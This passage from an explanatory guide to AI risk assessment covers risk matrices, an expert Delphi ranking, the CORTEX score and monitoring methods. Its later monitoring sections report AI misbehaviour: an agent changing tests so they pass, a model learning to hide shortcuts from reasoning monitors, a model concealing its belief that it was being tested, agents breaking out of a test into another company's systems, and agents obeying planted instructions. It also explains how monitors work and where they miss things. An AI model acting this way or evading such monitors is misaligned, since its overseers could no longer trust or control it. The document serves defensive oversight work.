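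A matrix also orders risks reliably when they are far enough apart. If each likelihood and impact level covers a tenfold range and the team adds the two levels together, a risk whose total is at least two higher always has the larger expected loss. The matrix can therefore separate risks that need attention this week from those that can wait a year. A team that needs to rank ten risks in the same corner should go back to the figures behind the levels, because the matrix cannot order them.

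### Expected losses, ranges and override rules

The shop's weekend fraud risk has a 1.5% chance a year of causing a £50,000 loss, so the expected loss is £750 a year. The plausible range for that likelihood was 0.45% to 5%, which gives £225 to £2,500. Banks return about 144 refunds a year, and if the average refund is £60, customers go without £8,640 a year. That is well above the top of the fraud range, so the returned refunds rank first.

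That comparison treats a delayed refund as a lost one. If nine in ten customers eventually get their money, the permanent loss is £864 a year, which falls inside the fraud range. The shop then has no good reason to call either risk larger. It could collect more data, but a daily refund limit and a more careful message to customers are both cheap, so it would do better to make the quicker change first and then the other.

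Expected loss can mislead when one event could finish the company. If the shop has £30,000 in the bank, a £50,000 fraud would close it, which an expected loss of £750 a year doesn't show. Ziosi and colleagues mention a standard technique, risk-bearing capacity, which sets out how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability. Financial firms also measure extreme losses directly. Value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that a firm will stay within in 95 years out of 100. For the fraud it is zero, because the fraud happens less than once in 20 years, so this measure misses the risk. Conditional value at risk includes it, because it is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The fraud happens in 1.5% of years, all of them among that worst 5%, so the average is 1.5 ÷ 5 × £50,000, or £15,000.

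A simpler safeguard is an override rule, under which the shop would send a named director any risk that might plausibly kill somebody or close the business, whatever its score. The rule needs a test for "plausibly", because people can imagine a chain of events leading from almost any risk to a death. One test is whether the team can write down each step from the hazard to the harm and give a reason for believing it.

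When nobody trusts the probabilities, planners can compare how options perform across many possible futures and choose one that works tolerably well in most of them. People who plan for climate change and natural disasters use this method, called robust decision making, but Ziosi and colleagues describe such techniques as largely untested for frontier AI.

### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

A ranking of all AI risks has to rely much more on judgement. Saeri and colleagues adapted their five-level severity scale for a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds.

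The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each of 24 risks, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming nobody took extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. Finally, they picked the three risks that worried them most.

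These five risks had the highest average severity without extra measures. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
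| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to release AI systems, and "power centralisation" means a few groups gaining most of the power and benefits. The five averages differ by only 0.05, so their order means very little. The order also depends on assumptions about what others do. With pragmatic measures, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) are more likely to lead to catastrophe than competitive dynamics.

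### How far the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues did not test the severity ratings for consensus. The average ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

For vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

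Their personal concerns varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common top-three concern, but only 26.8% chose it. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity, perhaps because the scale was not well suited to psychological harm.

The experts' probability estimates warrant more caution than their ranking of the risks. They were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who are already worried about AI may also be more likely to join such a study. The sample was 79% European or North American.

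Even with pragmatic measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. The question's format may have raised some of these estimates, since people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the catastrophe box simply because it is there. The estimates also can't be combined into a total, because the risks overlap. Without extra measures, 18 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10%. If those risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way.

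### What a global ranking can tell one organisation

The clinics can use the study to check their risk register for possible gaps. Experts gave health care a median vulnerability rating of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, for discrimination, and for overreliance and unsafe use. If the register lists no risks under one of these headings, someone should find out why.

The experts had no information about the clinics' exposure, permissions or controls, so their ranking cannot set the clinics' priorities. They ranked overreliance twentieth globally, but nurses' loss of skill may be among the most serious risks in the clinics' own register. A chain of clinics can do almost nothing about power centralisation, which the experts ranked fourth.

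Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks would be cheapest or easiest to reduce. A team with a fixed budget usually does more good by quickly removing a moderate risk than by spending time on a larger one it cannot affect.

### Sorting AI systems into tiers

A bank with 300 AI systems can't study every hazard in every system with equal care, so it also needs a quick way to decide which ones to analyse in full.

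The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It suggests that a bank can classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. As the consequences grow, a bank could restrict the system's autonomy, have people supervise it more directly, or get more independent testing.

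By this reasoning, the shop should examine its refund agent before the newer, more capable model that its marketing team uses to suggest slogans. The agent can spend money without anyone's approval, whereas a person has to approve a slogan before the shop uses it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, and how broad the system's permissions are. The law firm's summary also distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. For the shop's agent, a person in the loop would approve each refund, and a person on the loop would watch a list of refunds that have already been sent.

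The framework is guidance for examiners, and its language is mostly "may" and "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks also don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, the bank can record that under credit risk, so that people who understand loans will look at it.

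### The CORTEX score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a numerical score instead. They sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database into 29 kinds of vulnerability, such as leaks of personal data, and gave each one a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5 and an impact *I* from 1 to 5. They then convert the product of the two into a number between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

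The constant *k* controls how fast the curve rises, and the published results correspond to a value of 0.12. The final score adds five features of the system and its setting, each also between 0 and 1. With the default weights, it is

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

- *C* is the sensitivity of the context, which is higher for systems that serve patients or children.
- *G* is the level of governance and regulation that applies.
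- *T* is the technical exposure.
- *E* is the exposure of the setting, such as public access.
- *R* is the risk that remains after safeguards.

For a general-purpose chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set these five at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. After weighting, they add up to 0.4375. Discriminatory outcomes have the highest possible likelihood and impact, so *L* × *I* is 25 and *U* is 0.950. The score is 0.35 × 0.950 + 0.4375, or 0.770, the highest of the 29.

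The lowest score, 0.438, belongs to two vulnerabilities with a likelihood of zero, yet it is more than half the highest score on the list. For a diagnostic assistant in health care, the default settings add up to 0.5625 before anyone considers likelihood or impact. A failure with zero likelihood in that assistant therefore ranks above a chatbot failure with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3, which scores 0.543.

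The curve also flattens as *L* × *I* grows, which works against Muhammad and colleagues' stated aim of making severe combinations stand out. Increasing *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the final score, while increasing it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014.

Better governance can make a system look riskier, because the suggested value of *G* is higher for an organisation with externally audited processes than for one whose processes are only documented. Raising *G* from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.015 to the score, slightly more than the increase from 20 to 25 just described. A high *G* might make sense as a sign that regulators consider the use dangerous, but *G* would then stand for both the danger and the organisation's efforts to control it.

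The likelihoods come from ranking incident counts, which depend heavily on what people notice and report. Excessive trust caused by an interface, a problem that develops slowly and is easy to miss, is one of two vulnerabilities with a likelihood of zero, even though it has two recorded incidents. Muhammad and colleagues add a simulation that varies each likelihood by up to 10% in either direction, but this leaves the zero likelihoods unchanged.

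A company can at least see how the method reaches its ranking, and can change the weights. But in the published results, the five added features are the same for every vulnerability within one system, so the final order is the order of *L* × *I*. The shop would get the same ranking from a multiplied matrix, with the same faults. The examiners' three considerations are vaguer, but they would lead the shop to the agent that can issue refunds.

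### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

A ranking shows which risk is worst but not whether that risk is tolerable. An organisation may find that its top-ranked risk is trivial, or that even the tenth is a reason not to launch, so it also needs a criterion for deciding which risks to accept.

Some industries have numerical criteria. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation allows failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely no more than once per billion flight-hours. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year should expect one such failure a century.

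The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British practice, this means adding a control unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The clinics could use the same approach. Their limit is one misfiled urgent message a quarter, and the nurse rule leaves three. The nurse could also read every message that mentions any symptom, which would add 4,000 messages a month at 30 seconds each. At £25 an hour, this would cost about £2,500 a quarter. If it caught two of the remaining three, the clinics would pay £1,250 for each message caught and meet their limit.

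With a single limit the clinics could stop there, but under ALARP they have to consider reducing the risk further. Reading the other 36,000 messages would cost £22,500 a quarter and prevent at most one more misfiling. The clinics might reasonably refuse, if they record the reason and have considered how badly the patient could suffer. But if the supplier offered a free setting that sent doubtful messages to a nurse, the clinics would have to switch it on, even though they had already met their limit.

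The experts' estimates for AI are far above the nuclear range. A 10% chance over five years of a catastrophe that could kill more than a million people is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the upper limit of one in ten thousand. The AI and nuclear figures do not measure quite the same thing, and the 10% may be too high. But it would have to be many times too high to change the conclusion of Saeri and colleagues that many risk frameworks would treat the risk as intolerable.

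### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds instead of such numbers. A developer might decide, for example, that a model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon needs stronger security and stricter limits on use.

A developer can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, but estimates of catastrophic risk may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Showing by observation alone that a harm occurs less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without it occurring. Aircraft engineers can instead combine the measured failure rates of parts, but nobody has an equivalent list of parts for a model's behaviour.

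The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only one contributor to risk. Suppose a developer gives one copy of a model to 50 vetted researchers and lets anyone download another. Both copies have the same capability and cross the same threshold, but far more people could misuse the public one. Ziosi and colleagues say that thresholds often neglect such outside factors, including who the likely attackers are. Without a specific scenario of harm, it is also harder to explain why a safeguard is strong enough. Capability tests also don't detect some harms, such as breaches of fundamental rights, which even a mediocre model can cause by wrongly refusing someone a benefit.

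Developers also use thresholds differently. In the 2025 policies that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, Meta used them to trigger decisions such as not releasing a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI required stricter safety and security standards at each successive threshold. Two companies' models may therefore not be equally safe, even if both have stayed "below the threshold".

One proposed improvement is to start by setting a tolerable level of harm. The developer would then use a risk model to estimate how much harm a given ability could lead to, and set the threshold where the estimate reaches that level. This would tie the threshold to harm again, although the threshold would be only as reliable as the risk model.

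### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk in some baseline case. This is sensible up to a point, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

The result of a risk comparison depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use several. Some compare a model with human performance, while others compare it with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, a steady increase in risk can go unnoticed.

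The clinics could make the same mistake with their supplier's updates. Suppose they accept any update that misfiles at most 10% more urgent messages than the version it replaces. If the current version misfiles 2% of urgent messages, the next may misfile 2.2%. After eight updates that each use the full allowance, the rate would be 2% × 1.1⁸, or about 4.3%. Misfiled urgent messages would have risen from four a month to more than eight, even though every update passed. The clinics would probably not notice any single increase, because a sample of 200 urgent messages is too small to distinguish reliably between 2% and 2.2%.

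Competition can produce the same pattern between companies. If one developer accepts slightly more risk than its rival, the rival can point to that developer's model as the new baseline and accept slightly more risk still. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, a name they take from an earlier paper.

The clinics could prevent the gradual decline by comparing every update with a fixed baseline, such as the receptionists' error rate from before the assistant was introduced. Under a related principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This also prevents a decline, as long as regulators do not let the standard fall. But neither comparison shows that the starting point was acceptable, so the clinics still need their limit of one misfiled message a quarter.

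### Safety margins

A result exactly on the limit is not reassuring when the estimate is rough. The clinics' 2% came from a single month's messages, and the true rate could plausibly be 5%. At that rate, the assistant would misfile ten messages a month, and about 2.5 a quarter would get past the two checks instead of one.

The clinics could compare the top of the range with the limit, which would mean adding another control now, or they could collect more evidence. Ten months of data might lower the top of the range to 2.7%, which would leave about 1.4 a quarter, closer to the limit but still over it.

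The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when somebody connects it to better tools. The tests may not have brought out its full ability. Users may also get around the safeguards or switch them off. A developer could allow for these by triggering its safeguards well before the model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

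### Adding up unlike risks

An organisation can accept every risk in its register and still face too much risk overall. Suppose a hospital accepts any AI risk with up to a 2% chance of causing serious harm in a year, and it has 20 independent risks at 1% each. Every risk is within the limit, but the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly decide on one risk at a time and don't state the total risk. A weighted sum is the simplest way to calculate a total, but it requires weights for harms as different as a cyberattack, an injury and discrimination. It also doesn't show which risk produced the number or account for cases where one failure makes another more likely. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

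Some industries allow offsets, accepting an increase in one risk if an equal or greater reduction occurs elsewhere. This can work when the same people bear both risks. If the shop leaked one customer's address but prevented ten late refunds to others, that customer would be no better off.

A workable rule is to add up only similar harms and set a separate limit for each kind. The hospital could add up its 20 chances of serious injury, set a limit for the total, and do the same for privacy breaches. This requires someone to see all the risk registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes how to combine registers from individual systems into a single risk profile for the whole organisation. The OCC framework used by American bank examiners does not require banks to calculate a combined AI risk.

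### Who should set the limit

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits how often catastrophic failures may occur, and aircraft manufacturers have to show that they meet the limit. Frontier AI developers largely choose their own limits. They know their models best, but they lose sales if they set a strict limit and their competitors don't.

The Delphi experts saw the same mismatch. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and general-purpose developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing it. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary limits are not enough, because a developer who slows down to improve safety takes the loss alone while everybody benefits. The study does not test this argument, but the argument is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the limit for harms that fall on outsiders. Ziosi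 and colleagues mention proposals for public input, including panels that represent several groups.

A company can apply this idea without waiting for a regulator. The manager whose bonus depends on launching the booking assistant should not decide how many urgent messages it may misfile. The clinics could have a medical director set that limit after asking patients what they would accept, and require the director's signature on any change. Patients might accept a nine-day wait for a repeat prescription, but someone who has had a heart attack might not accept one misfiled urgent message a quarter.

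## What can monitoring tools detect, and what do they miss?

The clinics set a limit of one misfiled urgent message a quarter, but they will know whether the assistant stays within it only if somebody keeps counting them after launch. The online shop has the same problem with its refund agent. Nobody has time to read 40,000 messages a month, so most organisations use software for part of the counting, and the software also makes mistakes.

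### How a monitor works

A monitor compares a system's behaviour with what people expect of it, and alerts someone when the difference is large enough. The shop could build one for its weekend fraud risk in five steps.

1. Collect logs. The shop records the time, amount and order number of every refund.
2. Define normal behaviour. In October the agent made about 200 refunds a day, worth about £12,000. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily total usually varies, is £1,500.
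3. Score departures. The monitor subtracts £12,000 from the day's total and divides the result by £1,500.
4. Set an alarm level. The shop chooses a score of 4, which corresponds to £18,000 in a day.
5. Send an alert to a person who can switch refunds off.

If fraudsters take £50,000 at a steady rate over a weekend, they add about £1,000 an hour to the usual £500. Saturday's total passes £18,000 shortly before noon, by which time they have taken about £12,000. If the alert goes to an office inbox that nobody opens until Monday, the shop loses the whole £50,000.

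A lower alarm level gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. At a score of 2, or £15,000, the alert would come two hours sooner and save about £2,000. But if daily totals follow a bell curve, it would also go off on about eight ordinary days a year. The shop might do better to check hourly totals, which the fraud would triple, although these vary more from hour to hour.

If a harm leaves no trace in the logs, monitoring them will miss it at any alarm level. For example, the agent's logs don't record refunds that banks return.

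### Rules on actions and permissions

The simplest monitors check each action against written rules. The shop might forbid refunds above £200, second refunds on the same order, and emails to any address that isn't on the order. Software can apply these rules before the agent acts and block any action that breaks one. Doshi and colleagues derived an email rule of this kind from their calendar example.

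Rules rarely raise false alarms, and an employee can see at once why a rule triggered an alert. But rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, and none of these three rules would stop the weekend fraud.

A company can place such checks at several points. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), new US guidance recommends that security teams consider the model, the software that connects it to tools, the computer it runs on and the wider network, since each layer can have its own way to block access or detect odd behaviour. For the shop, one of these layers is the payment company's system, where a daily limit on total refunds would still work if the agent's own software failed.

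### Drift and the population stability index

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or users compared with a reference period. A common way to measure it is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. The team sorts cases into types and compares each type's share in the reference period, *p*, with its current share, *q*:

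PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is positive whether the share rises or falls, so increases and decreases do not cancel out. By convention, an index below 0.1 is considered stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth checking, and one above 0.25 indicates a major change.

Suppose a company runs a general chatbot with a million sessions a day, and sorts the conversations into three types.

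| Type of conversation | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Entertainment | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Personal problems | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The index is about 0.06, well under the usual alarm threshold of 0.1, so a dashboard would show green. But conversations about personal problems have grown by half, from 200,000 to 300,000 a day. If the chatbot handles a fixed share of them badly, the number handled badly has also grown by half.

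The index is even less sensitive to rare types of conversation. If conversations about self-harm rose from 0.15% of the total to 0.6%, four times as many people would be affected, but the index would be only 0.006. The share would have to pass 3%, more than 20 times its starting level, to set off the alarm.

A significance test has a different weakness, which is that with enough data it can flag changes that hardly matter. The chi-squared test measures whether a change is larger than chance would normally produce. With only 100 conversations, chance would produce a shift as large as the one from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 about 3% of the time. With a million conversations, a rise in personal problems from 20% to just 20.1% gives an equally strong result.

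Neither statistic reflects which type of conversation is sensitive. The company has to decide that and give the sensitive type its own alarm. For example, an alarm set to go off when the share rises by a fifth would go off when it rose from 20% to 24%, before it reached 30%.

If the users really have changed, an error rate measured on the old mix of conversations may no longer apply, so somebody should measure it again. The change alone does not show that the model has become worse at answering users.

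### Why an anomaly is not the same as a harm

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from an expected pattern, whether or not it hurts anyone. The shop expects 15,000 refunds in January, worth about £29,000 a day, so the £18,000 alarm would go off every day even though nothing is wrong. By the second week the staff would probably ignore it and could miss a real fraud. Comparing January's refunds with those from the previous January would avoid most of these false alarms.

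Monitors can also miss harm that is already part of the normal pattern. Banks return about 12 refunds every month, so a monitor based on the shop's past records would use 12 as the expected number. If the clinics use their first month as the reference period, the monitor's baseline will include a 2% rate of misfiled urgent messages, and it will report a problem only if the rate rises. A team therefore has to check the reference period for harm before using it as a standard.

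The same action by an agent can be right or wrong, depending on what somebody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the US guidance that CyberScoop describes, from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It uses the term "control incident" only for significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break its operator's limits. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction planted by an attacker doesn't meet that definition, because the attacker instructed it.

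The person who reads an alert needs enough context to find the cause. If a shop's AI agent sends £200 to an unfamiliar card, the alert should include the customer's messages and the agent's instructions as well as the payment.

### Classifiers and AI reviewers

Rules and drift tests work on amounts, permissions and categories. Companies judge what a conversation means with classifiers, which are models that score text for one kind of problem, such as threats or requests for weapons advice. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that the company makes from its own Claude models, either by giving them written instructions or by training them further. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of violation, and people review some of the results.

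A classifier that checks one message at a time can miss an agent that does something harmful in 40 harmless-looking steps. Developers of frontier models therefore also use AI reviewers, which read the transcript of a whole agent run and flag suspicious activity for a person to judge. Many of these reviews are offline, meaning they take place after the run has ended. The reviewer can then see everything the agent did but cannot prevent any of it, so offline monitoring is better suited to an agent that drafts reports than to one that sends money.

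Anthropic monitors its internal agents after the fact and also uses measures that block their actions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats the two separately. The blocking measures include classifiers that stop an action and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. An ordinary company can likewise block the few actions it cannot undo and review the rest later.

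People read only a small part of what these systems process. CyberScoop reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing. Painter attributed this to the volume of data. Experts told CyberScoop that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors works best.

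### The base-rate problem

The volume of data also makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose ten of the chatbot company's million daily sessions are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless session in 200. It produces

- 10 × 90% = 9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.5% = about 5,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 557 is true. At five minutes each, the 5,009 alarms take 417 hours to review, which would occupy 52 people for an eight-hour shift without a break. To cover seven days a week, the company would need at least 73 employees.

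The monitor is right about 99.5% of harmless sessions, but harmful sessions are so rare that most of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.0009%. By contrast, if the company ran the same monitor on 1,000 sessions that users had complained about, and 100 of them were harmful, it would raise 90 true alarms and four or five false ones. A supplier that advertises "90% detection" therefore gives its customers very little information about how many alarms they will have to read.

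To reduce the work, the company could review only a random sample of the alarms. It could also use severity-based routing, which sends the most serious alarms to a person and samples the rest. Or it could add a second-stage check, in which a slower, more thorough model checks each flagged session again before a person sees it. The table compares these options under assumptions that a real company would have to test.

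| Approach | Alarms people read each day | Staff per day | Harmful sessions they see, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 5,009 | 52 | 9 |
| Review a random 2% of alarms | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Route by severity | 446 | 5 | 6 |
| Add a second-stage check | 108 | 1 | 8 |

Sampling saves the most work but finds a harmful session only about once every five or six days. It is useful for learning why the monitor makes mistakes. For example, a reviewer who reads 100 false alarms may find that 60 are crime stories, and flagging those is a mistake that would be worth fixing.

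The routing figures assume that the most serious group contains 206 alarms, six of them true, and that staff also read 5% of the others. Routing works only if the monitor can tell which alarms are serious. It also leaves three harmful sessions a day among the other alarms, most of which staff don't read, and those sessions will tend to be the less conspicuous ones.

The second-stage figures assume that the careful model dismisses 98% of false alarms and keeps 90% of true ones. Review then takes one person instead of 52, while missed sessions rise from one a day to about two. That trade is attractive, but both models may make the same mistakes, especially if the same developer trained both. If the careful model dismissed only 80% of false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and the company would need ten or eleven reviewers.

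Anthropic monitors its internal agents in two stages. At the time of its August report, roughly half of the text from its agent software passed through the monitor at some point. A second pipeline then removed false positives and sent about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, few enough for a small team to read carefully. Readers can't tell from that figure how many harmful runs the monitor missed, or how many were in the traffic it never covered.

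### Harm that builds up across messages

Message-by-message checks are particularly weak at finding slow psychological harm. If the chatbot company flags only messages with a risk score above 0.8, it will miss a user who becomes dependent over six months but whose messages never score above 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag a huge number of ordinary conversations and still not distinguish this user from somebody who had one bad week.

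A monitor that adds up small changes for each person has a better chance of detecting a gradual rise. Suppose a user talks about personal problems on 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 days in eight successive weeks. The count never rises by more than one day from one week to the next. Each week, the company could subtract two from the number of days and add the result to a running total that is never allowed to fall below zero. The totals would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8, so an alarm set at 5 would go off in the seventh week. Factories use this method, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, to detect when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

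But a person is harder to interpret than a machine. The user may be going through a divorce and getting real comfort from the chatbot, so the alarm is a reason to ask how things are going and perhaps suggest other sources of support. The base-rate problem applies here too, because many users who talk more about their problems will be fine. Usage patterns cannot replace the questions about sleep and friendships that a company could ask its volunteers.

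### Monitoring what a model writes in its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can show an intention that isn't visible in the final action. If a coding agent writes that it will change the test instead of fixing the program, a monitor can flag the run even if the finished code looks fine.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning only works while the model keeps writing down what it is going to do, and developers can accidentally train it to stop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the written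 reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company modified a classifier used in training so that a model gains no reward for avoiding detection. It also reports that the company extended offline monitoring to most internal use of agents.

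Ordinary companies can make a monitor unreliable in the same way without training a model. Suppose the clinics keep rewording the assistant's instructions until their monitor stops raising alarms. The assistant may have become safer or may only have changed its wording. The clinics should keep a set of test messages that nobody uses while making adjustments, and have a nurse judge the results.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, because a model that can work out a difficult problem silently leaves less for a text monitor to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

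### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it generates its output. Some monitors read these activations directly, so they can detect information that the model uses but does not include in its output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation into a description in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the pair together and reward it when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Leaving important information out of a description makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

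In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. A monitor that read only the text would have missed that belief, which matters because a model may behave differently in a test. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

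However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Such checks are practical for an investigator looking at a few important cases, but not for a monitor that handles a million sessions a day.

By December 2026, some of Anthropic's production monitors were based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. Lindsey's team finds this approach workable, while a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. For now, they are best used alongside permissions, rules and text monitors, which fail in different ways.

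The shop cannot use these tools on its rented model because the developer does not give customers access to the activations. It can ask whether the developer monitors the activations and what it does when something looks wrong. A company that runs an open model on its own computers may be able to use one of these tools, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models.

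### Checking that the monitor is on and works

A monitor can only detect problems in traffic it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own estimate, but it suggests that wider coverage might have helped more than a better detector. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, suggests a similar gap at another developer.

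Two of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deal with detection. Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. The other eight cover preparation, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies wrote all ten mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

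CyberScoop says the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the passage it quotes in support covers only testing controls with both people and AI before using them. Either way, an AI monitor needs some check that does not depend on the same model.

The easiest check is a daily test, in which the shop could send a fake £20,000 refund total through its monitor every morning and require the person on duty to confirm the alert within 30 minutes. If no alert arrives, the monitor is off, the logs have stopped or the message went to someone who has left the company. The test would also quickly expose a dashboard that nobody watches, like the one in Hong and colleagues' design.

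Finding out how many harmful cases a monitor misses takes more work. The chatbot company's monitor leaves about one harmful session among 995,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer reading 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The company has to plant test cases instead. If it writes 100 realistic harmful sessions and the monitor catches 90, the true detection rate for sessions like these is probably between 83% and 94%. The result doesn't cover kinds of harm that the test writers didn't think of, so people who did not build the monitor should write at least some of the cases.

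Anthropic has tested some of its classifiers on a larger scale. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for weaknesses in the classifiers guarding against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those from bug bounties held between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for finding weaknesses. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of hundreds of participants, and Anthropic recorded it as complete in October. This is good evidence that automation can make such testing much more thorough, but Anthropic assessed its own success, and the result does not measure how much misuse the classifiers detect in ordinary use.

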